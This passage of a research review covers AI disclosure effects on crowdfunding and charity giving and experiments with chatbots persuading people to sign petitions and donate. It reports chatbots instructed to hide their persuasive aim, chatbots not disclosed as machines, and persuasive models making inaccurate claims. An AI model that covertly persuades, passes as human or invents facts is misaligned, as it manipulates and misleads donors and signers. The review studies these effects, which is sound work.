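Wang and Liang also compared the disclosures with one another. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored how detailed each one was and how authentic it sounded, meaning how personal and honest. It also judged whether AI had produced most of the project. A separate program measured how positive the wording was. Here are three invented disclosures for a card game:

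- **Detailed:** "Midjourney made the pictures on 12 of our 60 cards, and Priya painted the other 48."
- **Vague:** "AI may have assisted with some aspects of production."
- **Very positive:** "We're thrilled to harness the incredible power of AI!"

The table shows how much more or less money was associated with each feature, with the other three held fixed. The first three rows compare disclosures above the median with the rest.

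| Feature | Funds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| More detailed | 2.2 |
| More authentic | 2.0 |
| More positive | 0.60 |
| AI produced most of the project | 0.45 |

These are correlations, and creators who explain their AI use carefully may also be careful about everything else. Wang and Liang tested part of this explanation by adjusting for the detail, authenticity and tone of the rest of the page, and the results barely changed. They couldn't adjust for how many friends or followers each creator had.

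GPT-4.5's charity posts were much more positive than people's, so a language model asked to write the disclosure may use the positive wording associated with raising less money.

### Doubts about competence and honesty

To find out why wording might matter, Wang and Liang ran four online experiments with 318 Americans. Each participant read one project description with an AI disclosure based on a real Kickstarter page. Half saw a high level of one feature and half a low level. ChatGPT wrote whichever version didn't already exist. About 40 people saw each version.

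On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their willingness to pledge, the creator's competence, and their suspicion of "AI washing" (false or exaggerated claims about AI). The table gives the average for the high version first and the low version second.

| Feature varied | Willingness to pledge | Creator's competence | Suspicion of AI washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the work | 1.9 / 4.6 | 2.6 / 5.8 | 3.0 / 2.5 (not significant) |
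| Detail | 4.8 / 3.2 | 5.8 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 2.9 |
| Authenticity | 4.3 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 3.7 | 2.4 / 3.8 |
| Positive tone | 3.2 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 5.4 | 5.5 / 2.3 |

When AI did most of the work, participants thought the creator was less capable. In the researchers' analysis, this accounted for about 2.3 points of the 2.7-point fall in willingness to pledge. Suspicion of AI washing explained little of the fall, presumably because a creator who admits that AI did nearly everything isn't hiding much.

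Very positive wording made people suspect exaggeration. Those who suspected it thought the creator less competent, and those who doubted the creator's competence were less willing to pledge. Authentic wording reduced this suspicion, which was linked to higher perceived competence and more willingness to pledge. Detail, by contrast, mostly improved the creator's apparent competence directly, although it also reduced suspicion a little.

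These experiments were randomised, so they are better evidence than the Kickstarter correlations that wording matters. The two mechanisms are less certain, because participants gave all three ratings in the same survey. The main analysis leaves out 52 people who didn't perceive the feature as intended, though the results were similar with them included.

Every participant saw a disclosure of some kind, so the experiments can help a creator choose between two disclosures but can't show how much money a creator loses by disclosing.

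### More studies of the same rule

Singhal, Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Will Your AI Turn Backers Away?*, studied more than 63,000 Kickstarter projects launched from 2022 to 2024. They also found that projects with an AI disclosure were less likely to succeed, mainly because fewer people backed them, not because their creators set different goals. The penalty was smaller when the project description was easier to read and more subjective. This fits Wang and Liang's data, in which personal wording had an advantage.

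The penalty was larger for technology projects. *From human hands to machine minds*, which covers 10,682 American projects from the year after the rule, similarly reports that projects developing AI technology did worst. It also reports that projects did better when AI supported human creativity than when AI replaced it.

These studies all examine the same Kickstarter rule over overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A change in the kinds of AI project on the site could bias all their results.

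The results so far don't test AI-written appeals, because a backer may refuse to pay for a card game with AI-generated pictures without caring who wrote the page. Bai, Yao and Xu (2026), in *The Transparency Penalty Unraveled*, come closest to separating reactions to AI text from reactions to AI pictures. They analysed 41,073 Kickstarter projects, weighted so that those with and without disclosures were similar on average. Disclosing AI-generated text was associated with a larger loss of funding than disclosing AI-generated pictures. This gap was wider when the AI content was part of the final product than when it was only marketing material.

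This makes sense if readers object most to AI text when they are buying the text itself, as with a novel. But the gap could also narrow if backers disliked AI pictures on a campaign page just as much, so this doesn't mean that AI text there is harmless.

According to Kickstarter's *Can I use AI-generated content in my project?*, creators now answer separate questions about AI on the campaign page and AI in the final project. Future studies could therefore compare projects that use AI only on the campaign page, which would come much closer to testing AI-written appeals. Kickstarter also now bars projects in which AI output makes up most of the work, so the newer data should contain fewer of the projects that backers liked least.

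### The same charity letters with and without a label

Charity experiments avoid the problem of mixed uses because AI helps produce only the appeal. Niu and colleagues found that AI-written and human-written letters increased donations about equally when nobody mentioned AI. When the researchers told some participants that AI had been involved in a letter, it no longer increased donations.

The penalty applied whether AI had written the letter or only edited it, so it could also affect someone who writes their own story and asks ChatGPT to fix the grammar. That would make rewriting tools such as JustGiving's Story Enhancer as risky as tools that write the whole appeal.

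The experiment varied disclosure separately from authorship, so it can distinguish a dislike of the label from a dislike of the writing, which the Kickstarter data can't do. Labelling the letters removed the extra giving they had produced, but not all giving. The result doesn't prove that a labelled letter has no effect, since a small gain could have remained without the experiment detecting it.

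Marquette Today reports that in an experiment on medical crowdfunding by Xu and his colleagues, the donation amount fell by 22.5% when participants learned of AI's role. If the same percentage applied to the median medical campaign on GoFundMe, which received $2,207, the label would cost the campaign about $500.

Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, found that disclosing AI use in charity advertisements made people's attitudes to the advertisements less favourable. Loss of credibility partly explained both this and the effect on their intentions to donate. The harm to attitudes was smaller among people who thought of AI as more human-like. These outcomes are ratings, so they are weaker evidence than the donation results, but they are consistent with them.

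### A label that made no difference

AI labels don't always weaken a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

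The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The labels made no significant difference:

| Comparison | Difference in support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |

Of the people told that AI had written the message, 94.6% believed it. Excluding people who disbelieved their label widened the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

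The AI label could therefore carry a small penalty, but the comparison with no label makes a large one unlikely. At the lower end of that interval, the label would remove about 1.7 points from a gain of nearly 10. In the charity experiment, by contrast, disclosure removed the whole detectable gain.

### Why giving might differ from opinion

One likely reason is that the policy messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. A reader can weigh a fact about the price of imported medicine without knowing who wrote the sentence. But a line like "I lie awake wondering how to pay for the next scan" is moving only if somebody really does lie awake. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more personal and human.

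Baek and colleagues describe two earlier studies that support this. In a 2020 study by Bakpayev and colleagues, people responded well to advertisements that appealed to reason whether AI or humans had made them, but rated emotional advertisements lower when AI had made them. In a 2023 study by Arango and colleagues, people who knew that a charity advertisement was AI-generated felt less empathy, expected to feel less guilty about not giving, and were less willing to donate.

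Cost may be part of the explanation too. Answering a survey about college sports is free, while a label on a charity letter gives a hesitant donor a reason to keep $20. But cost can't explain everything, because disclosure also lowered people's stated intentions to donate, and stating an intention is free.

A donor also has to trust that the patient exists and will spend the money on treatment, whereas someone who changes their mind about a policy isn't relying on the author to do anything. Kickstarter backers also depend on the creator to deliver, which may be why doubts about competence mattered so much in Wang and Liang's experiments.

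The labels also differed. Calling the author "an expert AI model" may have sounded like a recommendation, while a plain statement that AI helped write a letter may sound like an admission.

The type of appeal seems the best supported of these explanations, but the experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. A direct test would ask people for real donations to one charity, using either a personal story or a factual case, each with or without the same AI label. If the explanation is right, the label should reduce donations more for the story. A label might also reduce signatures more for a petition built on a mother's account of her son's injury than for one built on accident figures, but none of these experiments counted signatures.

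### What donors say they want

Chappell and Koshy (2026) surveyed 1,020 American donors in September 2026 for *Donor Perceptions of AI*. They paid for the research themselves, and the organisation Fundraising.AI distributed it. Koshy also advises charities on fundraising.

Among donors, 32.3% said they would be less likely to give if a charity announced that it was using AI, and 11.0% said they would be more likely. The rest said it would make no difference or would depend on how the charity used AI. When asked which uses of AI by charities concerned them, 32.0% chose AI-generated content for appeals or reports.

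The survey measured stated attitudes rather than actual donations. It also asked about a charity using AI for any purpose, which could include sorting a mailing list. The answers are most useful for tracking opinions over time, and opinions don't seem to be softening. In 2024, 31.4% said they would be less likely to give, almost the same share as in 2026, although the share who called themselves very familiar with AI rose from 31.6% to 49.7%. Each year's survey used a different group of people, so the results don't show whether individual donors changed their minds.

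Meanwhile, 77.0% said that it was very important for charities to be open about their use of AI. Donors want this information even though many say it makes them less generous. Since readers usually can't identify AI text, fundraisers can avoid losing donations by not disclosing that they used it. Kickstarter can threaten to suspend projects that hide their use of AI, but where disclosure is voluntary, the fundraisers most worried about losing money have the strongest reason not to disclose it.

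James, in *1 Fundraising finding*, summarises research by Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026) in which disclosing AI use could make a charity seem less sincere unless it explained why it had needed AI. He advises charities to give a concrete reason, such as lower costs or faster help. An individual fundraiser who used ChatGPT because they were spending every evening at a hospital bedside would have an unusually good reason to give.

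## Chatbots that ask people to sign petitions

A petition page or charity letter gives everyone the same text, but a chatbot can ask what is holding someone back and respond to the answer. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that such conversations made people much more likely to sign real petitions, at least when researchers paid them to have the conversation.

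### How the experiments counted signatures

The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. About 3,200 people took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Six petitions appeared in both experiments, so there were ten in all.

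Participants first rated their support for one randomly chosen petition, and for the organisation behind it, from 1 to 7. About four-fifths then talked with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as recycling or antibiotics. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The chatbots ran on leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

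Afterwards the researchers asked everyone, including the comparison group, whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes then had to fill in a form with their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

Actual signatures are a much better measure than stated willingness to sign, because each one went to a real campaign and put the signer on its mailing list. The comparison group got the same request, so the results also show what a persuasive conversation adds to the request alone.

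### One extra signature for every five conversations

| Outcome | Experiment | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | First | +12.8 points |
| Signed the petition | Second | +19.7 points |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | First | +4.9 points |
| Left the money raised with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | First | +11.3 points |
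| Gave the organisation a 25p donation that the researchers paid for | Second | +6.1 points |
| Clicks in a dull task that earned money for the organisation | First | +2.3 clicks out of a possible 100 |

The first experiment produced about one extra signature for every eight conversations, and the second about one for every five. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these effects were similar to or larger than those in earlier randomised experiments on petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassers. The comparison is only rough because the earlier experiments varied a lot.

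The effects on money and effort were smaller. Participants in the first experiment had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked about the petition gave about 8p more of it to the organisation. In the clicking task, each click earned the organisation 3p, so 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7p. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition, so there is little evidence that the conversations made people work harder for a cause.

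The chatbots were trying to get signatures, though, so any extra donations were a side effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) studied giving as the main outcome and found that chatbots raised more than professional canvassers.

The effect on signing was 7 points larger in the second experiment than in the first, but probably less than half of that increase came from the new persuasion strategies the researchers had designed. One set of instructions, which told the model to supply facts about the issue, appeared in both experiments, and it raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16.2 in the second. Other possible reasons for the increase include newer models and the two new petitions, which the researchers had chosen because they concerned issues of high public interest.

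### Changing opinions and getting signatures

Most research on persuasion by chatbots measures opinions. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes the largest such study, in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The conversations shifted opinions by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and models that included more facts in their answers shifted opinions more.

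In the petition experiments, the most factual conversations did not bring in the most signatures, which suggests that people don't sign simply because a chatbot has changed their minds. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount for both, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures.

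Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether conversations that had a larger effect on support for the petition also had a larger effect on signing. The first experiment had 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, because five models each followed three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or practically zero. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was significant.

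Although thousands of people took part, these correlations rest on only 15 and 8 data points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from about −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, so a moderate link is still possible, and the second experiment alone couldn't rule out a strong one. Each data point in the first experiment is also an estimate from only about 430 people, and random error in these estimates tends to push a correlation towards zero.

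Still, the same few points showed a strong relationship between learning and opinion change. Versions of the chatbot that participants said taught them more also changed their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. Learning and opinions are both self-reported, which may make the link between them look stronger than it is, but the contrast is hard to dismiss because it appeared in both experiments.

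This finding compares versions of a chatbot rather than individual people, so a person who warmed to a petition during the conversation may well have been more likely to sign it. Persuasive conversations also raised both support and signing on average. But the finding undermines the practice of choosing the appeal that most changes people's opinions and then using it to collect signatures. On this evidence, that appeal might collect no more signatures than the others, or even the fewest.

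### Eight ways to ask

The second experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants. All of them increased signing.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tries to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | +23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 points |
| Commitment escalation | Move in small steps from shared values to a promise | +20.6 points |
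| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Anticipated regret | Ask how the person would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Information on impact | Show how one person's action leads to results | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
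| Information on the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause | +16.2 points |

Emotional activation ranked somewhere between commitment escalation and information on the issue. The overall average implies that the four strategies in that range raised signing by about 19 points on average.

With 1,000 people per strategy, chance could produce a gap of up to about 4 points between any two strategies. The combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions may therefore be due to chance, but its 7.5-point lead over information on the issue probably isn't. The combined strategy may have succeeded because a chatbot with several approaches can drop one that isn't working, which a static message can't do. The experiment didn't test this explanation, since a chatbot limited to one strategy could also adapt what it said to the person's answers.

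These results count against the idea that emotion is the main thing that gets people to act. The emotional chatbot and one that helped people make a plan both brought in many more signatures than a chat about recycling. The factual approach did at most 4.4 points worse than the emotional one, and the gap could be close to zero.

The emotional chatbot apparently stirred emotions, but three of the other strategies still had larger estimated effects on signing, so a weak emotional prompt doesn't seem to be the reason. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was meant to produce, such as strong feelings or a clear plan. Each single strategy generally scored highest on its own target.

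The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of emotional appeals. Emotional activation combined empathy with outrage, although Leach and colleagues found that words of kindness and generosity were associated with more signatures on Change.org petitions and outrage was not. If empathy helps and outrage doesn't, a chatbot that used only empathy might have done better. The other strategies also involved emotion, since regret is a feeling and facts about child poverty can be upsetting. The experiment therefore can't show how well an appeal with no emotion would work.

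The features the eight strategies shared may matter more than their differences. In each one, a chatbot discussed the cause for several minutes and tried to get a signature. The experiments did not test a chatbot that only described the petition and answered questions, or a good page of text, and either might have done nearly as well. Simon reports that conversations changed opinions 41% to 52% more than static messages did. But effects on opinions predicted effects on signing poorly, so conversations may not have the same advantage in getting signatures.

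Campaigns also have a practical reason not to rely on facts supplied by a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that the techniques that make chatbots more persuasive also make them less accurate. Four of the five people behind the petition experiments work at the institute, which is a government body. A campaign that tells its chatbot to cite a lot of evidence may therefore get invented surveys like those in the Cafcass petitions and, judging by these experiments, would gain no extra signatures.

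### People who already agreed

The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Supporters were people who had rated their agreement above 5 out of 7 beforehand.

Suppose Ruth and Colin each talk with a chatbot about a petition to protect trees. Ruth rated her agreement at 7 beforehand, but she has never signed a petition like it because nobody asked her when she had time. She signs this one, and her rating stays at 7. Colin rated his agreement at 3. After hearing about the wildlife in old woodland, he moves up to 4, which still isn't enough for him to give his email address to a campaign.

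In this example, only Colin changes his opinion and only Ruth signs. A more factual chatbot might move Colin to 5 without getting his signature, while one that asked Ruth to sign before closing the page might get hers without changing either opinion. This could explain why the effects on opinions and signing were uncorrelated. Political scientists similarly distinguish persuading people from mobilising existing supporters.

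Part of the pattern could be an artefact of the scale, because someone who starts at 7 can't move up. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it didn't explain the difference between the two groups. They describe the comparison as exploratory, so it needs confirmation. The pattern resembles the result of the Alaskan trial, where the heart postcard raised far more per person from previous donors.

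This is mostly good news for someone starting a petition, because their first readers are usually friends and relatives, many of whom probably agree already and only need a reason to act today. The petitioner may not need a chatbot, though. A message such as "Have you signed yet?" might be enough for Ruth, and she could read it in five seconds.

### When nobody has to talk to the chatbot

Every participant had agreed in advance to a conversation, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. Seven minutes at that rate costs £1.40, so a campaign that paid people the same rate would spend about £7 for each extra signature. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to talk to a chatbot for this long outside a paid survey. They also note that signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not extend to harder decisions such as getting vaccinated.

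Few people reply to chatbots in political campaigns. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group that supported one of the candidates texted voters, inviting them to put questions to a chatbot. More than 1.1 million people got the messages and just over 10,000 replied, or about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a similar figure from a company that sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. In another campaign, described in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), 1.7% of voters replied.

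The reply rate matters because it multiplies everything else:

$$\text{extra signatures} = \text{people invited} \times \text{share who talk} \times \text{effect of talking}$$

If a campaign invites 100,000 people to discuss a petition, 1% of them do, and the conversation works as well as it did in the second experiment, the campaign gains

$$100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.197 = 197 \text{ signatures}$$

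That is about one extra signature for every 500 invitations. Switching from the worst of the eight strategies to the best would raise the gain from 162 signatures to 237. Getting 2% of people to talk instead of 1% would raise it from 197 to 394. These figures are probably too high, since many people who answer a text send one line and stop, while the paid participants stayed for an average of seven minutes.

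*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes this argument more generally. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but even a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Tappin also worked on the petition experiments, where the best strategy was only about 1.5 times as effective as the worst.

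Chatbots also seem to persuade less when people choose what to talk about. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation assigned to other participants moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The experiment measured opinions, which may be a poor guide to whether people sign petitions, but it gives a rough idea of how much assigning a conversation can inflate results.

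The petition chatbots also hid their aim, an advantage that an honest campaign might not have. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 60 British policy issues. Some participants first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and showed its exact instructions. The card made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 issues. The direction of the effect is clear, although the statistical method pulls the 60 estimates towards their average, so they are not 60 separate confirmations. Nobody has tested whether such a warning would also reduce signatures. The warning might matter less to people like Ruth, who already agree with the petition and have no reason to resist it.

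The experiments are compatible with the disappointing results of Change.org's writing tool because the participants were already in a conversation about the petition, while a petition page may have no readers at all. Even a persuasive chatbot would have almost nobody to talk to on such a page, and it could not send the link to the author's friends.

A chatbot could be more useful on a page that already has many visitors, some of whom agree with the petition but leave without signing. It could also lose signatures there, because someone who would have signed in twenty seconds might tire of its questions and close the page. A petition site could test this by offering the chatbot to a random half of its visitors and comparing signatures per visitor in the two halves. The count would have to include everyone who ignored the chatbot, since the people who choose to talk to it are probably the most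 likely to sign anyway.

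## Chatbots against professional fundraisers

The petition experiments compared talking to a persuasive chatbot with chatting about something neutral, such as recycling. They show the effect of the persuasive conversation, but not whether a person asking for the same signature would have done better. That comparison matters to charities, because many already pay people to ask strangers for money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and several of the same researchers, compares chatbots and people directly.

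### A pound to keep or give away

The human fundraisers came from AppcoUK, a British firm whose canvassers approach strangers and ask them to donate. Its team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, so the researchers chose that charity to give the canvassers their best chance. Eighteen canvassers took part. They earned £140 an hour, and the four most successful won prizes of £250 to £1,000. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the researchers' earlier experiments.

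The researchers recruited 2,888 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each one to chat by text with Claude or a canvasser, or to chat with an AI about a neutral subject. A typical fundraising conversation had five turns, each a message and a reply, and lasted ten minutes. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Afterwards, everyone could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest.

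Claude had instructions to use only the "information on impact" strategy from the petition experiments, which means giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than the control group. Those who had talked with Claude gave 21.3p more than the control group, or 14.7p more than those who had talked with a canvasser.

These figures come from the paper's November 2026 revision. An earlier version put the lead at 10.8p (95% confidence interval 6.4p to 15.1p), so reports from the summer of 2026 may give smaller numbers. Claude had a clear lead in both versions.

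The paper also describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than AI's lead in pence, because it divides by the canvassers' gain, which is small and imprecise. In the earlier version, that gain was 6.4p, with an interval from 0p to 12.8p. Claude's gain of 21.3p would be less than twice the canvassers' if theirs was truly 12p, but more than ten times theirs if it was 2p. All 18 canvassers came from one firm, so another firm's might have done better or worse.

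### More donors and larger gifts

Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more on average. In the earlier version of the paper, the share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher and the average donor gave 12.9p more.

Larger gifts explain more of Claude's advantage than extra donors do, as this invented example illustrates. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who talk with a canvasser give an average of 45p, for a total of £27.00. With Claude, 66 people would give an average of 57.9p, for a total of £38.21. Six extra donors at 45p account for only £2.70 of the £11.21 difference, and larger gifts account for the rest. Other plausible starting figures give a similar split.

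The chatbots in the petition experiments also increased donations, but only by 4.9% of the participants' bonus, compared with 21.3% here. Those chatbots asked for signatures, while Claude asked for money. The comparison is rough because the causes and the size of the bonus also differed, but it suggests that a conversation mostly increases the action the chatbot asks for.

The contest can't show how much a charity would earn from such a chatbot. The £1 was a bonus participants had just received, while AppcoUK's donors had each given about £36.50 of their own money. Nobody knows whether an effect of 21p on a £1 bonus would grow in proportion with larger sums.

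As in the petition experiments, the researchers paid people to talk. A ten-minute conversation cost £2 and raised an extra 21p in donations. A real charity would need people to talk without being paid. If 1% of those it texted did so, as in the political campaigns, 100,000 messages would lead to 1,000 conversations and £213 in extra donations at the experiment's rate.

### Four and a half months later

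In September 2026 the researchers invited the participants back, typically about four and a half months after their conversation. They gave each person a new £1 bonus and, without another conversation, again asked how much of it should go to Save the Children. Neither the people who had talked with Claude nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

The follow-up included fewer than 3,000 people, too few to detect an effect as small as the one the heart postcard still had in Alaska a year later. The researchers also hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance, and the people who came back may have differed from those who didn't. Still, the follow-up should have detected an effect as large as the original 21p, so most of that effect had probably gone.

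How much this matters depends on the appeal. A family raising money for an operation next month needs each donor to give only once, so it doesn't matter if their enthusiasm fades afterwards. A charity that wants monthly donations has more reason to worry, because donors who no longer feel persuaded can cancel. Charities also send reminders, but the follow-up didn't test whether a second conversation would work as well as the first.

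### What happened when AI had to type like a person

The same paper includes three experiments on opinions, which may explain AI's advantage. Participants rated a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. AI changed opinions more than ordinary people, persuasion tournament winners, professional canvassers and elite debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions.

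The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began almost immediately. Over five turns, that would be about 270 words from the debater and 1,470 from the AI.

In the second experiment, the researchers removed this advantage. They limited the AI's replies in some conversations to about 51 words and made participants wait about 92 seconds for each one. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The table compares the groups. The debaters' number of claims is calculated from the reported increase after coaching.

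| Persuader | Checkable claims per conversation | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | about 5 | about 10 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 12 | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 37 | about 14 points |

AI lost its entire lead when it was limited to human length and speed. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, although they found it more human-like. This is good evidence that AI's lead in changing opinions came partly from writing more in the same time.

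The researchers think the number of factual claims explains much of the advantage. Groups of persuaders that made more claims per conversation changed opinions more, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. The number of claims mattered whether or not they were accurate. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

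The table also gives a reason to doubt this explanation, because the limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could have been chance. The debaters may have made up for having fewer facts in some other way, such as by choosing better ones. The limits on the AI changed the length of its replies, the waiting time and the number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't show which of the three changes eliminated its lead.

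For a charity, the finding about accuracy is the most worrying. If false claims work as well as true ones, a fundraiser could not tell from donations alone that a chatbot was inventing facts about what £10 buys.

### Why this may not explain the donations

The researchers did not limit Claude's length or speed in the donation contest, so it is unknown whether such limits would have erased its lead there too. The explanation for opinions can't simply be applied to donations, because in the petition experiments the most factual conversations changed opinions but did not bring in the most signatures. Claude's strategy did include facts about what a gift would do, but the contest did not test a version of Claude that used fewer of them.

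Participants' ratings don't settle the question either. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven of the single strategies from the petition experiments, although its instructions covered only one, information on impact. In the earlier version of the paper, the gap was widest for helping people plan when and how to act, at 15.0 points out of 100, compared with 10.3 for information on impact. Claude's lead on every strategy may only mean that people who enjoyed a conversation rated it highly on everything.

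They also found Claude more empathetic than the canvassers. By contrast, *Fundraisers concerned about AI impact on role, survey finds* (Civil Society, 2026) describes a survey of 160 charity fundraisers, many of whom agreed that AI cannot replicate empathetic communication. The fundraisers may have been thinking of a different kind of conversation. Canvassers normally work by voice or in person, where they can smile, pause or notice that someone is in a hurry, but in the contest they had to type.

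Typing was probably a serious handicap. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so the canvassers couldn't use prepared answers. They also couldn't start a reply while waiting for the other person to finish. A contest by phone would remove most of these obstacles, although a voice chatbot could compete there too.

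The result therefore applies best to fundraising that already happens by text, such as in a chat window on a charity's website. It applies less to door-to-door fundraising, and less still to a friend's GoFundMe page. The researchers acknowledge that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, and those people usually bring in a campaign's first donations.

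A charity would also have to decide whether to tell people that they were talking to a machine. Participants in the contest were not told, but 70.2% of the American donors Chappell and Koshy surveyed were concerned about AI bots presented as a charity's human representatives.

### A conversation or a page of text

Claude was compared with people, but a charity could instead put a well-written message on its website, which would spare donors a ten-minute conversation. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, tested whether a conversation persuades people more than such a message. They asked Americans to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators rate among the most effective in the world. Participants then talked with a language model that argued for the foundation,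 read a fixed message that a model had written for the same purpose, or had an unrelated conversation. Afterwards, they divided the dollar again.

*Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, a later account of the experiment, covers 1,949 people. It reports that the conversation increased donations to the foundation by 45.9% and the fixed message by 28.7%, relative to the control group.

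These are relative increases. If the control group had given the foundation 30 cents of each dollar, the message would have raised that to about 39 cents and the conversation to about 44 cents. The conversation's gain was 60% larger than the message's. Simon reported a somewhat smaller advantage for conversations over messages in changing political opinions, so the benefit of a conversation seems to extend to decisions about money. Part of that benefit may come from the extra time people spend on the subject, since a conversation usually takes longer than reading a message.

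A message can still be the better choice for a charity, because it achieved nearly two-thirds of the conversation's gain. If every visitor to a page reads the message but fewer than about 63% would agree to chat, the message raises more money. In the political campaigns that texted voters, the share who agreed to chat was far below 63%.

White and colleagues tested whether evidence can change where people give. The malaria result shows that it can, at least when a model presents it well. Many researchers think evidence can't do this because feeling drives giving, and adding statistics to the letter about Rokia did reduce donations. But the two experiments involved different decisions. Readers of the Rokia letter chose whether to give, while White and colleagues' participants had to give away the whole dollar and chose only who received it, so every extra cent for malaria nets came from someone's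 favourite charity. The experiment also had no emotional message for comparison, so it can't show that evidence works better than emotion.

### "I lost my home" or "she lost her home"

Fundraisers also have to choose who tells the story. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three experiments by Thomas Talhelm, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, and colleagues at Renmin University in China. In the first, 345 people read about a seriously ill fictional girl. The story was in the first or third person, and the researchers presented the fundraiser as a human or an AI. Readers divided 100 tokens, later exchanged for real money, between themselves and the girl.

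| Average gift out of 100 tokens | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 | 74.7 |

The AI fundraiser raised much more when it told the story in the first person than in the third, and the reverse was true for the human fundraiser. Talhelm had expected a first-person story from an AI to seem strange. The AI's first-person story and the human's third-person story raised about the same amount, and the difference of 4.9 tokens could easily be chance.

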